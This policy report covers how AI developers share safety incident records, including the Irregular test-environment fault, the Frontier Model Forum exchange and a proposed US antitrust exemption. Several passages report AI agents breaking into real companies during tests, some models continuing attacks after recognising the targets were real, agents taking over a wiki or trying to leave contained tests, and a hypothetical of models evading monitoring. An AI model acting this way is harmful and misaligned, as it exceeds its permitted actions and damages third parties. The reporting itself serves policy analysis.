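Irregular's customers, all four of them large companies, would have benefited first. Because they shared a supplier, they already had a way to hear about the fault that outsiders lacked. On 7 August, Martin reports, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected, and Google's case did not become public for another six weeks.

Few organisations can do this kind of testing. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report, says Irregular has about 35 employees and names METR and Apollo Research among the others with similar expertise. An entrant that hired Irregular after July would get the repaired environment without reading anyone's incident record. One that built its own practice networks to save money would need the record more, because it could make the same mistake.

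Such an entrant would also be unlikely to discover the problem by itself. Anthropic's July review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 5,000 tests would have roughly one chance in five of producing even one break-in, and it would still have to notice it. Incumbents run more tests, so they are more likely to learn about rare failures like this one. That advantage is worth little money, though, because checking a name and testing whether a network is really closed are cheap once a developer knows to do them. The main benefit of the record to the entrant would be avoiding the damage and embarrassment of breaking into somebody's systems.

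Large developers might have learned more from comparing how their models behaved. Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases after recognising it had reached real companies, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. In Anthropic's four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the model recognised that its target was real but carried on, while a newer Anthropic research model stopped. A developer whose model carried on would presumably want to know how rivals trained theirs to stop, but an incident record need not explain that, and rivals may regard the training method as a trade secret.

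Google's reason for staying quiet suggests that voluntary disclosure would miss some useful comparisons. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Yet other developers can learn from a safeguard that worked. According to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI said afterwards that the field had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that does not look like an ordinary security incident.

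Developers could get some of the benefit without sharing anything with rivals. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that customers be able to ask, months later, whether their tests ran on a configuration that turned out to be faulty. A contractor that logged which configuration each test used could warn every affected client without revealing one client's results to another. This would not help developers that use a different contractor.

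Developers in other countries might read the records without contributing any. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* says Chinese developers often withhold details of their internal safety tests, and that China's rules require them to report serious incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public. Chinese developers' technical papers do describe agents that cheat or try to leave a contained test. Still, if a US law made records public, Chinese companies would probably learn more from their American competitors than the American companies learned from them.

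### When two rivals tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic had tried a more deliberate exchange a year earlier. In early summer 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's messages conflicted with them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most of its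 simulations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and most of the models from both companies sometimes agreed with users too readily.

Each company learned about weaknesses in its models from tests it had not designed. Anthropic could see that Claude's caution made it less useful, and OpenAI could see that its general-purpose models cooperated too readily with misuse. The companies warned against treating the results as a ranking, because each knew its own models better than the other's and had designed its tests around its own.

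The exercise differed from the 2026 incidents in ways that matter for competition. The companies chose what to test and had time to discuss the findings, and the models were already on sale, so the results revealed little about future products. Entrants could also read the published findings, although nobody tested their models or offered them the same access. But the exercise tested model behavior, not the security of test environments, so repeating it would not have exposed the fault at Irregular.

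Even this limited cooperation took place alongside commercial suspicion. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic soon afterwards withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its ban on using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the withdrawal was unrelated to the cooperation.

### Lessons, signs of capability and hazardous detail

The records behind these episodes contain three kinds of information, and each has a different effect when a rival reads it.

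The safety lessons are the causes of the incidents and the fixes, such as Irregular's name check or AISI's real-time monitoring. Sharing them can help any developer while revealing little about who is ahead.

Incident records can show rivals how far a developer has got. Anthropic's July account mentioned an unreleased research model and how it behaved. A fuller record could reveal what such a model can do, how long it takes and how much computing power it needs. Some incidents reveal much less than others. Irregular argues that its main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the target lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken in.

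Hazardous detail, including working methods, stolen passwords and the names of organisations that may still be vulnerable, would help someone repeat an attack. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the organisations concerned. Irregular wants developers to agree on rules for sharing transcripts before the next incident.

### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race riskier

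Signs of capability also raise a safety concern beyond ordinary competition. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by being less careful. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

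A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. It gains from doing so if

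*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Once its lead is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still stay in front.

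Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Calculations from their model for two teams give more mixed results. The percentages in the table are the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown.

| Capability range and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
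|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

AI developers already have a fair idea of their own capability, so sharing would move them from the third column to the fourth. The danger stays the same in the first row, falls in the second and nearly triples in the last, where differences in capability are larger relative to what a team can gain by cutting safety.

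Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the effect can go either way. Teams that discover they are far apart have less reason to take risks, since the leader feels safe and the follower is unlikely to catch up. But if they discover they are close, both may cut safety to get ahead. In the model, a lead can improve a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and races are usually more dangerous when a small lead improves that chance more.

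The same reasoning creates a problem for mandated sharing even if the records contain no signs of capability, because any lessons that help a follower catch up shrink the leader's lead. In the public-information version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with complete enmity, cutting the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%. But the model assumes that safety always slows developers by the same amount, whereas useful safety records could reduce that slowdown for everyone. It also assumes a single race with one winner and no regulator. Today's developers sell competing products side by side and can lose customers after an accident, so the model describes them poorly unless one of them is close to a breakthrough that would shut the others out.

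Redaction can keep the lessons and remove much of the danger. This looks fairly easy in the Irregular case, because a developer can learn to check names and close connections without knowing which model broke in, how it did so or whom it attacked. Rivals already know a good deal about one another's released models from public tests, so redaction would mainly need to remove information about unreleased ones.

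Redaction works less well when the lesson is about the model's behaviour. In October, Anthropic said it had found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). That warning is useful, but it also reveals something about the model's persistence, and engineers trying to correct the same tendency would want the transcripts. Evaluation records are even harder to redact, because other developers can use a model's success rate in a simulated attack to judge both how strong their safeguards may need to be and how capable the model is.

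An intermediary could read the full record and pass on only what others need. METR has begun to do similar work. CNA reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it. METR had only partial access to OpenAI's data for its report on the Hugging Face attack. Under a sharing law, an intermediary could remove attack methods and details of unreleased models while keeping the causes and fixes, and developers would have less opportunity to redact embarrassing details. The intermediary would need enough expertise to recognise dangerous details, and rivals would have to trust it with their secrets.

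## The Frontier Model Forum exchange and the proposed US antitrust exemption

The largest AI developers already fund an intermediary for some of this information, the non-profit Frontier Model Forum, but it serves only its own members. The Forum began in 2023 with a mandate to set up secure channels for exchanging safety information. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement that lets them tell one another about certain dangers of their most advanced models. Congress is considering a bill that would protect developers from antitrust suits over such exchanges and over agreements to delay their models. Neither the agreement nor the bill requires companies to share anything.

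### What the members exchange

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information they may exchange. "Vulnerabilities" are weaknesses in a model, such as a working jailbreak or a way to poison its training data. "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, so members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

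The list covers much of what an evaluation record contains and some of what an incident record contains, but it fits a developer's own mistakes less well. For instance, the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment was neither a weakness in a model nor an attack on one, although what the models did with it might count as a capability of concern.

Members also accept limits on how they use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, designing evaluations, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Members may also use the information to generate artificial training data that closes known safety gaps in their models. This use is hard to separate from commerce, because retraining a model to resist a newly reported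 jailbreak makes it both safer and easier to sell to customers such as banks.

After a year, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance and build test datasets for requests about biology and cyber security that could serve good or bad ends. The update credits the exchange with helping members make their models safer but gives no figures or examples, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. Membership did not replace public disclosure. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had been parties to the agreement for more than a year, yet Anthropic reviewed its own tests because of OpenAI's public report on the Hugging Face attack.

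### How an outsider could join

A company must join the Frontier Model Forum to receive the information. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to society, publish its guidelines for evaluating those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work, help pay for it for at least three years, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations.

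Most of these conditions have a plausible safety purpose. A company with poor security could leak the jailbreaks it receives, and one with no safety staff could do little with them. The capability test is harder to defend on safety grounds, because an entrant may qualify only once it no longer needs much of the help. The three-year commitment could deter a start-up with eighteen months of funding. xAI develops frontier models but is not a member, so size alone doesn't explain who is a member.

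In February 2026 the Forum announced plans for a pilot exchange with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it was still working on the expansion. If the pilot includes only companies already at the frontier, it would help a firm like xAI but do little for a newcomer. The Forum also intends to distribute some safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

### Using the exchange against copying

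In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began using the Forum to counter distillation of their models by other companies, which is both a commercial threat and a danger. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A company can also distill another developer's model by sending very large numbers of questions through ordinary accounts and collecting the answers, usually in breach of the provider's terms.

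Developers have a serious safety reason to cooperate against distillation. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could use the copies for cyberattacks, and criminals could use an openly released copy without any provider monitoring them. A developer that sees only its own traffic may also miss a campaign that spreads its questions across several providers.

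But distillation is also one of the cheapest ways for a lagging developer to catch up, and each member of the exchange benefits when its rivals find it harder. Suppose a start-up compares its new model with five commercial ones by sending each of them 200,000 systematic questions. One provider mistakes this for distillation, closes the account and passes the start-up's details to the others. If they close its accounts too, one mistake will have cut the start-up off from most of the market. Providers would reduce that risk if they shared the patterns of questions that indicate distillation and each investigated its own customers. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow developers to share, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

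### How US law treats exchanges among competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing any harm to competition against the agreement's benefits to competition.

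Courts normally judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that such exchanges can make a market more efficient, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), it had ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that told one another their latest prices on request. They had not agreed what to charge, but a few sellers dominated the market and the boxes were nearly identical, so knowing a rival's price was enough to weaken competition. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), which concerned oil companies that compared salaries, a federal appeals court also considered how recent and specific the data were and whether the public could see them.

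The Forum's exchange looks risky by some of these standards because frontier AI has few leading sellers and members keep what they exchange confidential. The content is mostly technical, which looks safe by other standards. The main exception is test results for unreleased models.

A safety motive does not by itself make a restraint on competition lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. The decision poses little legal risk to developers that share jailbreaks, since each remains free to compete, but a much greater risk to developers that agree to hold back new models.

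In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors. The guidelines included safe harbours, which are conditions under which an authority says it will not challenge conduct, although the law itself stays unchanged. One safe harbour covered joint research as long as at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A project involving all six Forum members might not have met that condition. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaborations.

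A company can still ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter," which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. In 2014, both agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a legal analysis on Mondaq says that statement could serve as a model for AI. But agency guidance governs only the agencies' own discretion. Courts may find it persuasive, but it doesn't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses.

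Congress has also provided a middle course in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies of a joint research venture are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages, and courts must judge the venture by the rule of reason. The agencies publish the participants' names and the venture's general purpose, so an excluded rival can at least find out that the venture exists.

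### The exemption bill, clause by clause

Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. A tracker entry, wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026), lists it as S. 5105, introduced on 23 July 2026. On the same day, Robert Latta and eight colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or H.R. 9914. The House sponsors include Obernolte, Trahan and Moran, who wrote the incident-reporting bills. Each version went to its chamber's judiciary committee. The details below come from the Senate text.

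**Covered risks.** The exemption applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which is the potential for an AI system to do any of the following:

- be stolen, distilled, developed or deployed by China, Iran, North Korea, Russia or an entity they control, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
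- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health;
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down;
- improve AI capabilities autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or that benefits one of the four countries.

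The proposed exemption's list of dangers would probably cover the Hugging Face attack and a model escaping from its test environment. It would not cover an agent that deletes a customer's files or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, even though both are common enough for other developers to learn from. Unauthorised access expressly includes systematically questioning a model to distil it. However, if a domestic start-up copied a customer-service assistant this way, the exemption would apply only if the copying created one of the listed dangers.

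Under the bill, two or more companies or other bodies outside the federal government could provide or exchange information or "assistance" about a covered risk. They would have to act in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of identifying, studying, preventing or reducing the risk, although an insubstantial part of the activity could serve another purpose. A recipient would have to use what it gets for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another engineers or computing equipment. That would be worth far more to a struggling firm than a list of jailbreaks, and the lender could choose whom to help.

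**Agreed delays.** Developers could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI, if their only purpose is to reduce covered risks. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait after giving notice, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers and competitors might see several launches delayed at once without knowing that the developers had agreed to it.

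The proposed exemption is an affirmative defence, so a developer facing an antitrust suit would bear the burden of showing that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. This is a safeguard because the developer holds the evidence about its own motives. Developers could still be sued, but the exemption would help honest defendants win.

The bill's exchange clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The ban on exchanging cost information could affect ordinary evaluation records, which often state how much computing power a test or safeguard used. These exclusions apply only to the exchange clause. Most of the listed conduct could hardly be presented as a delay for safety, but a boycott might be. If several developers agreed to limit the use of their models by a customer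 they considered dangerous, it is unclear whether that would count as a protected restriction or a boycott.

**Injunctions.** The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an arrangement if the developers failed to prove their defence, or if the arrangement was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Because the second ground concerns safety rather than competition, an agreed delay that reduced the risk would stay exempt however much it raised prices.

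Suppose three developers discover that their newest models can all evade monitoring. They send a notice on Monday, and on Tuesday they stop releasing such models for six months. A business customer that has to keep paying for older models sues for its losses. If the developers prove their motive, the customer loses, even if prices rose by 20% in the meantime. The government could end the arrangement by showing that it makes the world less safe, perhaps because a less careful foreign developer is using the six months to take the lead.

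The bill does not require developers to share records, admit rivals to an exchange, or explain a refusal. Existing law would still apply to conduct outside the exemption. The bill would make a closed exchange legally safer for its members without changing who belongs to it, so an entrant would benefit only if incumbents chose to include it.

### The defence bill

Ten days before introducing the bill, Schiff and Banks had tried to attach a similar text to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Their amendment appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July, on the pages that open with *Senate Resolution 801*. It covered exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, whereas the later bill also expressly covers the agreement to delay. Under the amendment, developers could have discussed a joint pause without antitrust risk, but there would have been some doubt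 about whether they could agree to one. The amendment also omitted the word "distilled" from its clause on foreign adversaries, although its definition of unauthorised access already included distillation.

The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", a routine step that leaves a text available for later debate. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to begin work on the defence bill failed the next day, with 50 in favour and 46 against, because Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the level of spending. Such a vote needs 60 in favour to pass. By early November the Senate had still not taken up the bill or debated the amendment.

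It is not entirely clear how far the exemption got. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had "secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, but her headline refers only to an attempt to add one. Congress had not agreed on a final defence bill by mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain after the elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. The exemption could still enter a compromise text, but the House and Senate bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

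### The case for an exemption

Supporters of the exemption note that sharing is voluntary, so a company's lawyers can easily avoid the legal risk by advising against it. The Forum argues in its May brief that uncertainty about what companies may share adds to the commercial and legal fears that already hold them back. Most of the benefit of sharing goes to other companies and the public, so even a small chance of triple damages may outweigh what the company itself gains.

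Guidance would only partly solve the problem, because it can't bind private plaintiffs. According to Mondaq's analysis, aggressive litigants might sue over safety measures that the agencies accept. A new administration can also withdraw guidance, as the agencies did in 2024. A developer that discovers a dangerous jailbreak can't wait weeks or months for a business review letter.

On its own terms, the argument for protecting agreed delays is stronger than the argument for protecting information sharing. A developer can share jailbreaks with its rivals today with little legal risk, but it can't safely agree with them that all will pause. If each developer believes a pause is wise only when the others pause too, none will pause alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe the same problem in their racing models. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that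 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow waiver so that competing developers can coordinate on safety. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) describes a much broader request from AI companies to Congress and regulators, for an exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI, however, has said that it needs no waiver to cooperate on safety. Because OpenAI belongs to the Forum and has exchanged information there since 2025, its position weakens the claim that antitrust law hinders ordinary sharing. The Forum's brief gives no example of an exchange that legal doubt prevented. Such cases may well exist, since conversations that lawyers stopped leave little trace, but so far the only public evidence for them is the developers' own statements.

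### The case against

Officials of both parties have objected. Ferguson said in Washington in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". If the leading developers merely agreed to slow down, they would lose some of their advantage as rivals outside the agreement caught up. But their advantage would grow if they could also set the pace together and help shape rules that bind everyone else, leaving newcomers to meet requirements designed around large companies. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reports that some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the biggest firms.

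Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and that AI has no exemption from them. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division in the same period, argued that developers do not need to coordinate to sell safe products, and that antitrust law already allows them to collaborate on safety when they have good reason to. On this view, an exemption would add nothing to lawful exchanges and would mostly protect conduct that ought to stay open to challenge. Hanley and Rao (2026), of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against concentrated economic power, call the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

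Kanter's argument works better for incident records than for delays, because a developer can warn its competitors about a fault in its test network without restricting anyone's output. But the claim that each developer can make its own product safe doesn't fully address the worry about a race. Several opponents of an exemption prefer regulation that binds all developers because it would address that worry without letting rivals negotiate the pace among themselves.

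### Guidance without an exemption

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked unnamed experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection. Most of the quoted respondents reject a statutory exemption, and the largest group also says agency guidance would help. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thinks the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent agencies from trading competition for safety, and prefers guidance partly because agencies can change it as the technology changes. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance, because they consider explicit coordination without either a "slippery slope".

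The Chamber does not say how many experts it asked, and it asked them about slowdowns, so their answers are weak evidence about sharing records. Still, specialists who think even slowdowns need no exemption would presumably think the same about sharing incident reports.

The government seems to be moving in the same direction. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in September that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and pointed to the 2014 cyber statement. The department was reportedly considering new guidance at the time. Guidance on technical incident records could follow the cyber model quite closely and remove much of the doubt with little harm to competition. Guidance on release dates, capabilities or the pace of research would be much harder to write, because developers compete on them.

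The choices differ in what they would mean for a company outside the exchange:

| Legal route | Effect on private lawsuits | Agreed delays | Admission of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Plaintiffs may sue for triple damages | Risky, even for safety reasons | A court can sometimes order fair access |
| Agency guidance or a review letter | Does not bind plaintiffs, but may persuade a court | Agencies could refuse to include them | Agencies could make fair access a condition |
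| Exemption bill | Developers win if they prove good faith and purpose | Protected after notice | Members decide |
| Mandated sharing | Depends on the statute | Not part of the duty | The law decides |

Guidance can help entrants, an advantage its supporters seldom mention. An agency can say that it will view an exchange favorably only if the members admit outsiders on reasonable terms. The exemption bill would remove that bargaining power in advance.

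### Project Glasswing and the firms left outside

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how selective access can affect competition. Since April 2026 it has given chosen organisations early access to a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, so that they can fix their systems before attackers find the same flaws. The initial partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all Forum members, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Meserole cites the project as an example of developers using dangerous capabilities for defence. ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, published a critique of the project's implications for firms outside it.

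The disadvantage can be serious even if nobody intended it. For example, two companies might check hospitals' software for weaknesses, one with the model and the other with older tools. If the first finds forty flaws in a week and the second finds six, the hospitals will move to the first. Some may stay after the model goes on general sale, because changing security suppliers is troublesome. A small software maker outside the project may also have to leave flaws in its products unrepaired for longer than its larger competitors do.

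A good argument for limiting early access is that a model that finds flaws for defenders will find them for attackers too, and Anthropic can supervise fifty partners more easily than fifty thousand. If it had released the model to everyone at once, the small software maker might have faced more attacks before it could repair anything. Early partners also fix software that outsiders use, including widely shared open-source code, so outsiders get some of the benefit. How much outsiders lose overall depends largely on how long the partners' head start lasts.

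The comparison with the Forum is imperfect because Glasswing shares access to a model, while the Forum shares knowledge about risks. Information about jailbreaks and causes of failure is easier to share and redact, so withholding it from a competent developer for long is harder to justify. Glasswing is also mainly one company's decision about its own product, and US law generally lets a company choose its customers. The Forum is an agreement among competitors, which courts examine more closely when it excludes a rival.

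The closest precedent is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative of newspapers that shared news reports. Under its rules, an applicant that competed with an existing member could face a heavy payment and a vote of the membership, while other applicants got in easily. The Supreme Court upheld an order that barred members from considering the competition an applicant would bring, though the cooperative did not have to admit everyone. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court added that excluding a company from a cooperative is automatically illegal only if the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need.

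An entrant would struggle to win such a case against the Forum today. It would have to show that the shared records, which are confidential, matter a great deal to competition. Much safety knowledge is also public, which suggests that a developer can compete without the records. An entrant might have better evidence if members had fixed a fault months before outsiders heard of it.

### Would a duty to admit all developers help?

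A law could require the Forum, or any exchange like it, to admit every developer. For a start-up that trains its own models, this would remove the capability test and possibly the three-year payment. It would not help the security company or the small software maker in the Glasswing example, because neither develops AI models.

If an exchange had to admit all applicants, a developer that was copying its rivals' models through distillation could join and learn how they detect it. So could a company controlled by one of the four countries named in the bill. An exchange therefore needs some rule for excluding applicants, and the *Associated Press* decision suggests what a fair one would be. The exchange could turn away applicants with poor security or a record of misuse, but not those that merely have few customers or small models. An independent body would have to apply the rule, since members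 have an interest in finding their competitors untrustworthy.

Existing members might share less if more companies joined. The Forum attributes the value of its exchange to trust and a deliberately narrow scope, and six companies that have worked together for years will probably be franker than sixty that haven't. If Google didn't want sixty companies to read about a weakness in its model, it could tell Microsoft privately and contribute nothing to the exchange. If other members did the same, the entrant would learn little from joining.

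Admission therefore helps a developer only as far as members contribute, and both the Forum's agreement and the exemption bill let members choose what to contribute. Mandated sharing would add a duty to supply specified records, which makes it harder for members to contribute nothing. In its brief, the Forum warns that broad triggers for mandatory disclosure can discourage companies from volunteering early signs of trouble, and it considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses. A law could therefore require developers to share the causes and fixes of serious incidents with all qualified developers, while a smaller voluntary exchange continued for tentative findings. Incumbents would still hear rumours and partly confirmed problems first, but entrants would no longer depend on their goodwill to learn what had caused a serious incident.

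## What safety work costs smaller frontier developers

Shared safety records matter most to new developers that lack safety knowledge, but smaller developers usually complain of other shortages. DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează* reports that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said at a Berlin summit in late 2026 that Europe has enough talent but needs capital and computing power to train sophisticated models. He was arguing for a European AI strategy, so he had a reason to stress money.

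Others without that motive have described similar obstacles. The Department of Justice's *Promoting Competition in AI*, a summary of a May 2024 workshop, includes concerns about expensive chips, the price of access to proprietary data, and large firms that control what smaller developers need. By then, the UK's competition authority had counted more than 90 investments and partnerships linking the biggest technology companies to AI model developers.

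### Safety budgets and computing budgets

Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety, so any comparison with their other costs is rough. The appendix to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on their safety practices, shows what a serious testing programme involves. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested the model's grasp of dangerous biology with several sets of questions. One had 350 questions on virology, and another had 108 on laboratory protocols, which 19 scientists with PhDs also answered for comparison. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with weapons. Such specialists are expensive, but a programme of this kind needs only dozens of them.

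Running tests can be cheap too. The index reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for under $50 a run in the cheapest cases. At $50 each, the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would have cost about $7 million. Longer runs would cost more, and the $50 excludes the cost of engineers to build the practice networks and read the results.

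Suppose a mid-sized developer employs 50 safety staff at €400,000 a year each. It also spends €10 million a year on outside experts and computing power for tests, and €5 million a year on lawyers and audits. The total is €35 million a year, or €105 million over three years. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that Mistral recently raised €3 billion, which Mensch said would pay for more computing capacity and better models. Three years of the hypothetical safety programme would use 3.5% of that.

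Shared records would save only part of the €105 million. The developer would still have to test its own model, employ people who understand the results, and pay its lawyers. If the records saved it €15 million a year, it would save €45 million over three years, or 1.5% of the money Mistral raised. Even if this estimate is wrong by a factor of three, computing power still matters far more. A start-up with €50 million a year would notice a saving of that size, but it could not train a leading model anyway.

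Some evaluation records would be more useful to an entrant than others. The 19 scientists' answers are useful to any developer because they don't depend on which model is tested. The questions can also be reused if they stay out of training data, since a model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability. An intermediary could prevent this by running the questions on an entrant's model and returning only the score. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic found that its newest models could solve nearly all of its capture-the-flag exercises, so an entrant close behind would learn little from copying them.

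### What the safety grades show

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Founded | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
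| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | No |

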